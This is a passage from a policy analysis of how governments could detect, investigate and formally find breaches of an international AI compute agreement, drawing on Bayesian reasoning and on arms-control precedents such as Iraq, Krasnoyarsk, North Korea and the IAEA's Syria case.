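The prior is the easiest number to dispute. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) notes that the need to assume one has long been controversial even among radar engineers, who can at least test their equipment on known targets. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) describes a model for assessing whether the host of an arms inspection is cheating, whose tables contain thousands of probabilities with few data to base them on. Two allies with different priors can read the same report correctly and still disagree about what to do. A government that distrusts the suspected party might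 start at 20 per cent instead of 2, and a single alarm would then raise its estimate to 69 per cent.

The prior also depends on whether analysts are asking if a state is cheating or which site it is using. Suppose they are certain that a state has one hidden cluster somewhere among 1,000 candidate buildings. An alarm at one of these buildings raises the probability that the building holds the cluster from 0.1 per cent to just under 1 per cent. Analysts may therefore have strong evidence that a state is cheating long before they know which site to inspect.

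### How much proof each response needs

A government can make two mistakes, acting against an innocent state and failing to act against a guilty one. Let W be the harm of the wrong accusation and L the harm of letting a real breach continue. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when the probability of a breach, p, satisfies

p > W ÷ (W + L)

A harsher response does more damage if the accusation is wrong, so W rises and the necessary probability rises with it. With invented values for the ratio, the standards might look like this:

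| Response | W ÷ L | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 0.05 | 5% |
| Demand an inspection | 0.25 | 20% |
| Impose sanctions or cut off chips | 2 | 67% |
| Use force | 19 | 95% |

In the example above, one alarm would justify a question, two independent alarms an inspection, and three sanctions. Even three would not justify force.

L should count only the extra harm of choosing the next milder step instead of force, since the alternative to force is seldom doing nothing. If L counted the whole of any catastrophe that a breach might lead to, it would be enormous, and the formula would seem to permit force on slight evidence. After the attacks of September 2001 the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, reportedly argued in this way that the government should respond to a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. If an inspection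 could settle the matter before the response window closes, bombing the site first gains little and L is small. But if the window is three days and an inspection takes two weeks, L is large, and the pressure to act on weak evidence is very hard to resist.

Courts also require stronger proof for graver charges. In 2007, when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, the International Court of Justice required evidence that was "fully conclusive". In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the court allowed more room for inference because a state often can't get direct proof from another state's territory. Nuclear safeguards go further in the accuser's favour. The IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council when inspectors cannot verify that it has diverted no nuclear material, even without proof of a bomb programme. A compute agreement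 could adopt the same rule for unexplained chips, but honest operators with poor records would then risk being accused of a breach.

Waiting for certainty is also risky, because a state may be able to divert many chips without leaving unambiguous evidence. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about a scenario by the AI Futures Project, quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute before a deal without giving the United States such evidence. The estimate assumes a competent effort that begins a year before the deal. Even 0.1 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 20,000.

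### Convincing other governments

A government that is sure of its evidence still has to persuade others, and that often means revealing how it got the evidence. If it releases a sharp satellite image, others learn what the satellite can see. If it releases an intercepted call, the speakers learn which line to stop using. In 1983, after a Soviet pilot shot down a Korean airliner, the United States played recordings of his radio transmissions to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union admitted the shooting, but it also learned which of its radio channels Japan could hear. If a government describes its evidence only in general terms, others have to take its word.

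The accused state can also call the evidence forged. The Soviet ambassador to the United Nations did so during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, until his American counterpart displayed aerial photographs in the Security Council chamber. Photographs would be less convincing today, since anyone can fabricate a realistic image.

One answer is to share a lead that others can check themselves. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so a government given coordinates can buy its own picture without knowing whether the tip came from a spy or an intercept. This works for large buildings but would not reveal a hundred chips in a basement.

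A treaty body can also examine secret material in private. In February 1993 the IAEA showed its board American satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites that North Korea had not declared. The board had reason to trust the photographs because the IAEA's own chemical analysis, which no American agency had supplied, had already contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

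The United States accused Iraq of hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and invaded in March 2003. The accusation seemed likely even before new evidence, because Iraq had deceived inspectors in the 1990s. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate stated as fact that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Specialists at the State and Energy Departments disputed parts of the nuclear case, but their dissent had little effect on the public argument.

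On 5 February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented evidence to the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. He used satellite images, intercepted calls and informants' reports, the same kinds of evidence that states would rely on to show a breach of a compute agreement. Powell said that trucks in one image of a munitions depot were decontamination vehicles for chemical weapons. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, replied nine days later that the movements there could just as easily have been routine. In one recorded call, Iraqi officers discussed making sure that no forbidden ammunition remained at a site, which they might have said whether they were hiding weapons or checking that an old dump was empty.

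In his speech, Powell cited four human sources for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The main one, an Iraqi engineer in Germany codenamed Curveball, had invented his story, and the CIA had not questioned him directly before the war. American military intelligence had labelled another of the four a fabricator nine months before the speech. Citing four sources made the claim look much stronger than it was.

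Outsiders discredited the nuclear evidence once they could examine it. The IAEA received copies of documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger only in February 2003, and its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council on 7 March that they were not authentic. He also reported that Iraq had probably bought its disputed aluminium tubes for rockets, as it claimed. The agency's 218 inspections at 141 sites had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme, he said.

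By mid-February, Blix's inspectors had carried out more than 400 unannounced inspections at over 300 sites. They found a small number of empty chemical munitions, and no chemical or biological weapons. Iraqi papers left about 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for, and Blix warned the council against concluding either that such weapons existed or that they did not. Many officials in Washington assumed the missing bombs were in a hidden stockpile, which is the same mistake as assuming that a million untraced chips are in a secret cluster. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

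Bayes' rule shows how much the inspections in Iraq should have changed officials' confidence that it had banned weapons. Suppose an official was 90 per cent sure that the weapons existed, and that each round of inspections had an even chance of finding them if they did. After three rounds that found nothing, he should have been only 53 per cent sure. An official inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that analysts had tended to discount evidence that contradicted the prevailing theory. Inspections cannot clear a suspected party if analysts treat every failure to find weapons only as proof of how well they are hidden.

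On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks in Iraq would take months. The invasion began thirteen days later. Nothing in the inspectors' reports suggested that Iraq would gain a decisive weapon in the meantime, so waiting would have done little harm. Governments that suspected a breach involving a cluster of 10,000 AI chips might have only three days to decide what to do, and could not count on a second report from inspectors in that time.

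## Asking for an explanation and demanding an inspection

The quickest way to learn what is inside a suspicious building is to ask the government that controls it. If the answer is unconvincing, other states can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. Either step warns the suspected party, which may then hide evidence or finish the training run.

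### The MIRI draft's timetable

The MIRI draft provides for both steps. A state with a concern notifies the suspected party and sends copies to the head of the treaty's technical body and to the Executive Council. The steps after that have these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Suspected party acknowledges the notice | 36 hours |
| Suspected party gives an explanation | 5 days |
| Executive Council decides whether to inspect | None |
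| Both sides accept the inspectors | None |
| Suspected party opens the site | 24 hours after the Council calls for an inspection |
| Inspectors finish and report | None |
| Council decides whether there was a breach | None |

If the explanation takes the full five days and the Council calls for an inspection the moment it arrives, inspectors enter the site on day six. The wording could also mean that the five days start only with the acknowledgement, which would delay entry to seven and a half days. In six days, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform twice the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, while a cluster of 1,000 would reach about a fifth of the limit. The timetable therefore works much better against small clusters than large ones.

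The draft lets any party with credible information request an inspection without first asking for an explanation. If the Council agreed at once, inspectors could enter a day later.

Scher and colleagues hope the timetable is short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they act alone. But the Council has no deadline at any stage, so nobody can know how long the wait will be. The Council may ask the technical body for more documents or hold closed technical sessions, and a suspected party with a seat on the Council could keep asking for more of both.

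The draft also sets no standard for the explanation, so a one-line denial would meet the five-day deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues took the outline of their procedure, allows ten days but requires the accused state to supply enough information to answer the concern and to explain how that information resolves it. A compute agreement could borrow this rule. If the accuser asked what draws 10 megawatts in a particular building at night, the suspected party would have to answer with equipment invoices or photographs that others can check against satellite images.

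### Who can stop an inspection

Since the MIRI draft's Executive Council needs consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the chemical convention, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* has the opposite voting rule:

| | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | All Council members must agree to inspect | Inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote against it within 12 hours |
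| Suspected party's vote | Counts if it is on the Council | Does not count |
| Choice of inspectors | Accuser and suspected party must both approve | Head of the treaty organisation chooses |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the Council's call | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country |
| Yearly limit | 20 in any one party's territory | None |

Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes on the convention's 41-member Council, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Members may vote against a request only if they consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

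Drafters could not copy this rule unchanged for a council of two. If the United States accused China, both would have to abstain and nobody would be left to vote. Under the convention's rule the inspection would go ahead automatically, while under the MIRI draft's rule it would not happen. Drafters would have to choose between these outcomes, because a two-member council has no neutral members to judge whether a request is reasonable.

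The limit of 20 inspections a year would make an automatic right to inspect less open to abuse. Under the current draft, the United States and China do not need that protection because each can veto any inspection. Whether 20 inspections would be enough depends on the quality of the leads. In the earlier example of a cluster hidden in one of 1,000 buildings, a single intelligence source would flag about 100 buildings, and inspecting 20 of those would find the cluster about 18 per cent of the time. If a second, independent source of the same quality checked the same 1,000 buildings, both sources would flag only about 11. Inspectors could visit all of those within the limit and would find the cluster 81 per cent of the time.

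Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely mainly on their own intelligence gathering. The technical body must share everything it collects with both powers, and both have inspectors at declared facilities where large training runs happen. The veto therefore does the most harm at an undeclared site, where neither has inspectors.

It could also make violence more likely. The draft allows a party to use force as a last resort, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. China could therefore use its vote to keep American inspectors out of a building, and the United States could still bomb the building without the Council's approval.

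### A right that no state has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. By July 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. No report of a request had appeared by the end of November 2026 either, even though several governments were by then pressing Sudan over its army's alleged use of chlorine.

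In April 2025 the United States determined that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons in 2024. At an OPCW meeting in July 2026 it demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors, as reported in The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). As a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States could have requested a challenge inspection, which Sudan would have had no right to refuse, but it imposed a second round of sanctions instead. Britain did not request a challenge inspection either. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* it asked Sudan to complete a national investigation and share the results.

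Some states used the convention's milder procedure and asked Sudan for clarification. The OPCW told The National (2026) in September that this process was under way. More than ten weeks later, the organisation's head, Sabrina Dallafior, said she was disappointed that Sudan had still not supplied enough detail, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). The convention's ten-day deadline for replying is evidently not enough to produce a useful answer.

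Sudan's case also shows why the suspected party should not have a vote. Sudan has a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council until May 2027, as allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports. Under a consensus rule like MIRI's, Sudan could block an inspection of itself until then.

Governments seldom explain why they have not requested an inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. One is probably that a request carries risks for the accuser. A request must include the information behind the suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. The Council then considers whether the request was an abuse and whether the accuser should pay towards the inspection.

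States have also had easier options, such as special missions arranged case by case. The OPCW lists missions of this kind to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Germany, Malaysia and Britain over the past decade. Germany and Britain were willing hosts because they wanted help investigating poisonings, but a state hiding a cluster of AI chips would be less willing.

A government that is already convinced of a breach may see no reason to wait for inspectors. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead and that one of the targets was a questionable choice.

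Some officials and analysts have warned that an inspection right loses its power to deter if nobody uses it. Practical preparations also suffer. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had not told its implementing body, the OPCW, where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had supplied no information on radio frequencies. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously delay an inspection. Parties to a compute agreement that promised access within 24 hours would have to settle visas, airports and flight clearances before the first case.

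Inspections may be easier to request if they are routine. Under New START, a 2010 treaty on nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year without accusing the other of anything. They did so regularly until the pandemic interrupted inspections in 2020. A compute agreement could likewise treat its 20 inspections as a yearly allowance that each side expects the other to use.

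### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Delegations from the two governments discussed suspected breaches privately in the Standing Consultative Commission in Geneva. Each side decided for itself what information to provide, and the commission could neither order an inspection nor rule on who was right.

In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because one deep inside the country could help guide a nationwide missile defence. The American representative on the treaty's commission told his Soviet counterpart that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in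 space. A classified American report, described in The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, concluded that the radar could not track space launches.

Soviet officials kept giving this explanation after at least one of them had privately admitted a breach. Vitaly Katayev, who advised the Soviet leadership on arms control, wrote in a December 1986 note, published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He added that the Americans had received many explanations about space and disputed them. In 1987, Soviet officials let a group of American congressmen tour the unfinished site, but the tour did not settle the argument.

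Moscow then tried to settle the dispute without admitting a violation. One internal paper, also published by George Washington University, suggested dismantling the equipment as a last resort if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks reports that in 1988 a Soviet negotiator informally proposed that the two countries jointly run the radar to track objects in deep space, and said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it.

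The United States insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. In August 1988 it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. In private it was more flexible about what dismantling would involve. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* considered letting the Soviet Union salvage part of its investment for other uses, alongside a joint statement on the treaty.

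In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. This admission came six years and three months after the radar was detected. The threat to future arms agreements and the change of leadership in Moscow probably did more than the commission to bring it about.

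A large data centre could cause the same kind of dispute, because outsiders can see the building and still disagree about its purpose. The United States could safely wait six years because the unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no advantage, but a large data centre might complete a forbidden training run before such a commission first met.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The IAEA, which inspects nuclear programs, can itself request a special inspection when a state's declarations and routine inspections leave important questions unanswered. No government has to openly accuse the state, although the agency may act on intelligence from its members, as it did with North Korea.

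On 9 February 1993 the agency's director, Hans Blix, asked North Korea for access to the two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. The agency's board saw the American satellite photographs later that month and gave North Korea a month to comply. North Korea responded on 12 March by announcing it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the inspectors had still not seen the sites.

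North Korea had no vote on the board, but it kept the inspectors out, and they had no means of forcing their way in. Removing the suspected party's veto from the MIRI draft would not guarantee access either. But a state that now has a treaty right to block an inspection by voting against it in the Executive Council would be breaking the treaty if it refused entry once the Council had called for one.

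The demand was still useful because it forced North Korea to decide within weeks whether to admit inspectors. The board also took the refusal seriously because the agency already had chemical evidence against North Korea. The refusal would have been much less persuasive if the only evidence had been an anonymous informant's tip about a building.

### Managed access at a data centre

A government may have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from its computers. The usual answer in arms control is managed access, in which the host shows inspectors enough to settle the question and shields everything else. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host must demonstrate its compliance but may protect secrets unrelated to the convention. If it offers less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to agree with the inspectors on another way to establish the facts.

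The Chemical Weapons Convention allows hosts to remove papers, cover sensitive equipment and log off computers before inspectors see them. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take a sample from a pipe, but at a data centre the computers are the evidence, so a compute agreement would need different rules about what the host may hide.

At an undeclared site, inspectors would need to see fairly little, because under the MIRI draft the presence of the chips is the breach. They could identify and count the chips and check the cables between machines with every screen switched off. They wouldn't have to open every rack. If AI chips filled a tenth of the racks, opening 20 at random would have an 88 per cent chance of revealing some. If the chips filled only one rack in a hundred, the chance would fall to 18 per cent, so inspectors would also need to look at the power supply and cooling to decide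 which racks to open.

Inspecting a declared site is harder, because the chips there are lawful and only their use is in question. Wasil and colleagues think a visit could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their own activity. Inspectors might also interview staff, audit documents and perhaps review the code. The host would want to protect its customers' data, its model weights and any training methods that give it a commercial or military advantage.

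The MIRI draft permits more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at the most sensitive sites, such as intelligence agencies' data centres, but not all such methods are ready. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), examined three approaches to checking AI commitments and found that some mechanisms are more mature than others.

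The host could also destroy evidence before the inspectors arrive. The MIRI draft gives the host up to 24 hours to open the site, during which officials from another party may watch the building and search people and vehicles that leave. These checks should be enough to stop anyone from removing the hardware. Ten thousand H100s, for example, fill 1,250 eight-chip servers of about 130 kilograms each, so the owner would have to move about 160 tonnes of equipment past the officials.

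Data is much easier to remove. The operator could send a model out over the network and erase the logs without anyone leaving the building. It could also keep training, and a cluster of about 30,000 H100-equivalents could complete an entire run of 10^24 FLOP within the 24 hours. The draft's article on challenge inspections does not require the operator to stop work, disconnect the network or preserve its records.

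A stricter rule could require the operator to halt large jobs as soon as the Council calls for an inspection, keep all logs and saved versions of models, and close outside connections that essential services do not need. Observers with access to a power meter could check that the site's consumption had dropped. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, a day's halt on 10,000 chips would cost an innocent operator about $480,000. The accuser could reimburse the operator if inspectors found nothing. At declared sites, the technical body can already order chips switched off when it cannot verify how they are being used, but the United States or China may veto the order.

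### How to read a refusal

Refusing an inspection is evidence of a breach only to the extent that guilty states refuse more often than innocent ones. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a site holds a forbidden cluster, and that a guilty state would refuse 80 per cent of the time. If innocent states would refuse half the time because they fear for their secrets, a refusal raises the probability of a breach only to 29 per cent. If managed access protected those secrets so well that innocent states refused just 5 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise it to 80 per cent. Protecting the host's secrets therefore helps the accuser too, because it leaves an innocent state with little reason to refuse.

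States often refuse an inspection while appearing to accept one. In 2020 Russia asked OPCW inspectors to help investigate the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. A year later the visit had still not taken place, because Russia set stricter conditions than other countries had, according to TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons*. Sudan set up its own committee and circulated the committee's interim report at the OPCW in July 2026. Later that month the United States said that an internal committee was no substitute for an independent OPCW inspection. Sudan complained the same day that Washington had ignored its offer to receive American experts, the Sudan Tribune (2026) reported.

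Inspectors can test an objection by offering a way round it. If the host is worried about a customer's data, the inspectors can offer to count chips without examining the drives. If it objects to an inspector's nationality, they can offer someone from a third country. A host that rejects every alternative has probably not given its real reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to assess in their final report how much access and cooperation they received. A compute agreement could require the same, so that governments later deciding whether there was a breach would have more than two conflicting accounts of what happened.

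### Accusing in private or in public

A private question makes it easier for the suspected party to correct a mistake. A government that has just learned of an illegal training run by one of its companies can stop it and report it without first having to defend itself in public. The accuser can also share details that it would not want to publish. Under the MIRI draft, the first notice goes only to the suspected party, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. But under the chemical convention, once a state takes its question to that treaty's Council, the Council must tell all parties about the request.

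Publicity can make it harder for a state to admit a breach. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that press allegations of Soviet cheating in the early 1980s made it harder for the Standing Consultative Commission to resolve them. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar had become a matter of "face". The Americans were determined to make the Soviet Union admit a major violation, and the Soviets were equally determined not to. When Shevardnadze finally admitted it, he had to answer complaints at home that the government was neglecting Soviet interests.

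But the Soviet Union also used the private channel to repeat an explanation that its own officials doubted. Secrecy suits a government that wants time, and it leaves other parties unaware that they may need to prepare. A public accusation warns them and makes it harder for the accuser to drop the case quietly in exchange for an unrelated favour. It works best when the accuser can show its evidence. The United States has publicly accused Sudan of using chemical weapons, but Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* called on the US government to publish the evidence behind its sanctions and also urged a challenge inspection.

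Under a compute agreement, whether to ask for an explanation first or demand an inspection depends mainly on how fast the suspected cluster could finish its run. If the cluster has 1,000 chips and the accuser has a month to spare, there is time to ask privately. But for a run just above 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 chips, waiting five days for an explanation would use up the response window, so the accuser would do better to request an inspection at once. Where there is time to ask, the treaty could require the technical body to inform all parties if no adequate explanation arrives by the fifth day. The suspected party would then know how long it had to correct the breach in private, and the accuser would not have to make a separate political decision to go public.

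## Making a formal finding of non-compliance

Once inspectors have reported, or the suspected state has kept them out, other governments have to decide whether that state broke the agreement. A non-compliance finding is a treaty body's formal decision that it did. The accuser has usually made up its mind by then, so the finding matters most to states without their own spies and satellites. It gives them an agreed account of the facts and a reason to join a response, and they can defend that reason in parliament and in court.

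A finding also gives the accuser some legal protection. International law lets an injured state respond to another state's breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as withholding benefits it owes that state under a trade treaty. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that advises the United Nations, warned in its 2001 commentary on state responsibility that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, because they are unlawful if there was no breach.

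Treaties often allow penalties only against parties that a council has judged to be in breach. Under the MIRI draft, a council that finds a violation may order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what Scher and colleagues call protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. A party may take protective action itself without a finding if it has "credible evidence".

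### Who reports and who decides

Inspectors can establish how many chips were in a building and what they were used for. Governments insist on deciding whether those facts amount to a breach, because they have to pay for any response and risk retaliation. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, accepts this division of roles for nuclear safeguards. He wants the IAEA's Board of Governors and the Security Council to decide, but wants the agency's staff to give them analysis as well as evidence, since raw data would mean little to most governments.

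The division works only if governments can't dictate the technical report. The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to seek or receive instructions from outside the agency. The MIRI draft protects its technical body less well. The Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, appoints the body's head for four years and can recall him. Neither country could dismiss him alone, since a recall needs consensus, but either could deny him a second term.

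If inspectors establish that a training run exceeded the limit, the council only has to choose the consequences. A refused inspection or a gap in the logs requires much more judgement.

### The IAEA's route to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the Statute sets out the nuclear procedure:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states.
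3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred, by a simple majority of those voting.
4. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem at once.
5. The Board reports the case to all members of the agency, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.
6. If the state doesn't correct the problem in a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials.

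According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board can make the finding, demand a remedy and report the case all at once or one after another. The agency's full membership can suspend a state's rights for persistent violations by a two-thirds vote. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state, which requires nine of its 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States.

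The Statute makes most of this compulsory. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* argues from its wording that the Board must report non-compliance to the Security Council. In practice, both the Director General and the Board have discretion. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) noted that the Board's rules leave it largely to the Director General whether to report anything. Under states' safeguards agreements with the agency, the Board "may" report a case, but must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

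Even the use of the word "non-compliance" has been disputed. In 2003 the United States pressed the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, to use it about Iran, because it expected the word to send the case straight to the Security Council. The agency's lawyers told him that the choice was his and that "breach" meant the same, and he wrote "breaches". Findlay, writing in 2016, found that the staff had avoided "non-compliance" in every later case, which left the Board to decide when to use it.

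Governments still have no agreed definition of non-compliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, finds this surprising, given that the agency has made six formal findings, against Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. He defines non-compliance as a material breach, a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. He argues that the Board should also find it more likely than not that nuclear material was diverted. In his view, the Board cannot infer diversion merely because it doesn't know what the material was for, and it must investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

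The same problem would arise over unexplained chip-hours at a data centre. Without a definition of material breach, a compute council could treat three forgotten servers as seriously as a secret training site, or judge them by who owned them. A treaty could prevent this by listing breaches that the council must treat as material, such as any undeclared cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents.

### Libya, South Korea and Syria

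The Board's discretion shows in three cases from 2004 and 2011:

| | Libya, March 2004 | South Korea, November 2004 | Syria, June 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared activity | Weapons programme | Laboratory enrichment and plutonium separation | Construction of a reactor |
| Cooperation with inspectors | Full | Close | Poor |
| Board's decision | Non-compliance | "Serious concern", no finding | Non-compliance |
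| Vote | None, by consensus | None | 17 for, 6 against, 11 abstentions |
| Report to Security Council | For information only | None | Yes |

Libya had already agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme when the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency considered its case. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, told the Board that inspectors had received unrestricted access to every location they asked for, according to the Arms Control Association. The Board's resolution found Libya in non-compliance but praised its corrective steps and asked ElBaradei to report the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only" (United Nations, 2004). The Council took note six weeks later and imposed no measures.

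South Korea also came forward, telling the agency in August 2004 that in June it had discovered past enrichment experiments, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the agency's inspectors confirmed a series of undeclared experiments between 1982 and 2000 but found no evidence of a weapons programme. The quantities were small, but in one experiment scientists had enriched uranium to 77 per cent, not far below the level normally used in bombs.

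South Korean diplomats lobbied against a referral. Western diplomats quoted in Dawn's *Seoul urges UN not to report it to Council* said the country would "lose face", especially given the allegations against North Korea. According to Business Recorder, a South Korean official took comfort that the Director General's report described a "failure to report" and did not mention non-compliance. The Board's chair concluded that the failure was of serious concern, and the Board took no further action.

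Israel destroyed Syria's alleged reactor in September 2007, before the IAEA's Board voted on the case. The agency concluded that the site was very likely a reactor, and the Board found that Syria should have declared its construction. Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims* reported that China and Russia voted against the resolution. Several governments that abstained thought the case for referral was too weak, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. Because China and Russia could veto sanctions in the Security Council, the referral had little chance of producing any, and it produced none.

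The Board's different treatment of Libya and Syria is fairly easy to defend, since both received a finding and the Board was milder with the state that opened its sites. Its treatment of South Korea is harder to justify. A small quantity is a good reason for a mild penalty, but it doesn't change whether a state broke its duty to declare. Romania is the closest comparison. In 1992 its new government disclosed that the previous regime had separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium. The Board still found non-compliance and reported the case to the Security Council for information.

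The Board could therefore have done the same with South Korea, as it had with Libya eight months before. By not making a finding against a friendly government, it also gave Iran's defenders an argument. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) compared the 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium that South Korea used in its unreported enrichment experiments with the 8 kilograms that Iran used in similar ones, though Iran had concealed much more than those experiments.

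A finding of non-compliance can depend as much on the voting rule as on the evidence. Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, described the IAEA Board's vote on Syria as a margin of nearly three to one, which is true of the votes cast. But the 17 votes for the finding were one short of a majority of the whole Board. If a compute council required a majority of all its members, the same result would not produce a finding, because abstentions would have the same effect as votes against.

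### How the chemical weapons body suspended Syria's vote

The OPCW found a way to assign blame without the Security Council. From 2015, a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations examined chemical attacks in Syria and blamed the Syrian government for several. Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible.

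The staff set up an Investigation and Identification Team. In April 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The "reasonable grounds" standard is lower than the one a criminal court applies. The team said it had no authority to make a final finding of non-compliance and left that to governments.

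In July 2020 the governments on the OPCW's Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities behind the attacks. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the full membership voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation. Russia argued throughout that the organisation had taken over powers that belonged to the Security Council.

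The suspension was a mild penalty for the use of nerve gas, and it came four years after the attacks. In a compute agreement, the same penalty could be very severe. If China lost its vote on the MIRI draft's two-member council, the United States would decide everything alone, so China would probably leave the agreement before that happened.

A compute agreement could more usefully copy the team's mandate. Before any particular report was due, the mandate had already given the technical staff the right to identify a violator, and no single government could withdraw that right. The MIRI draft already allows the head of its technical body to publish detailed information if he thinks this may reduce the risk of human extinction. That clause is in an article on testing models, so drafters would need to extend it clearly to suspected breaches. They would also need to exempt it from the two powers'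 veto.

### Findings that one state makes alone

Each year the US State Department sends Congress a report on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. US law requires the report, and no foreign government votes on its findings. The report also covers the United States' own conduct, which the department has regularly judged to be in compliance.

The State Department can say how confident it is in a finding, which a yes-or-no vote would not show. President Ronald Reagan's first report of this kind, in January 1984, concluded that the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was "almost certainly" a violation. A year later his administration dropped the qualification. In 2014 the department accused Russia outright of violating a missile treaty, but in its 2020 report it raised concerns about Chinese activity at a nuclear test site without alleging a proven breach.

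A national finding is quicker than an international one. The first Krasnoyarsk finding came six months after the United States detected the radar. But a national finding is much less persuasive, because the accuser writes it, chooses what to declassify and suffers little if it is wrong. After the mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons, many governments would want more than an American assertion about a secret data centre.

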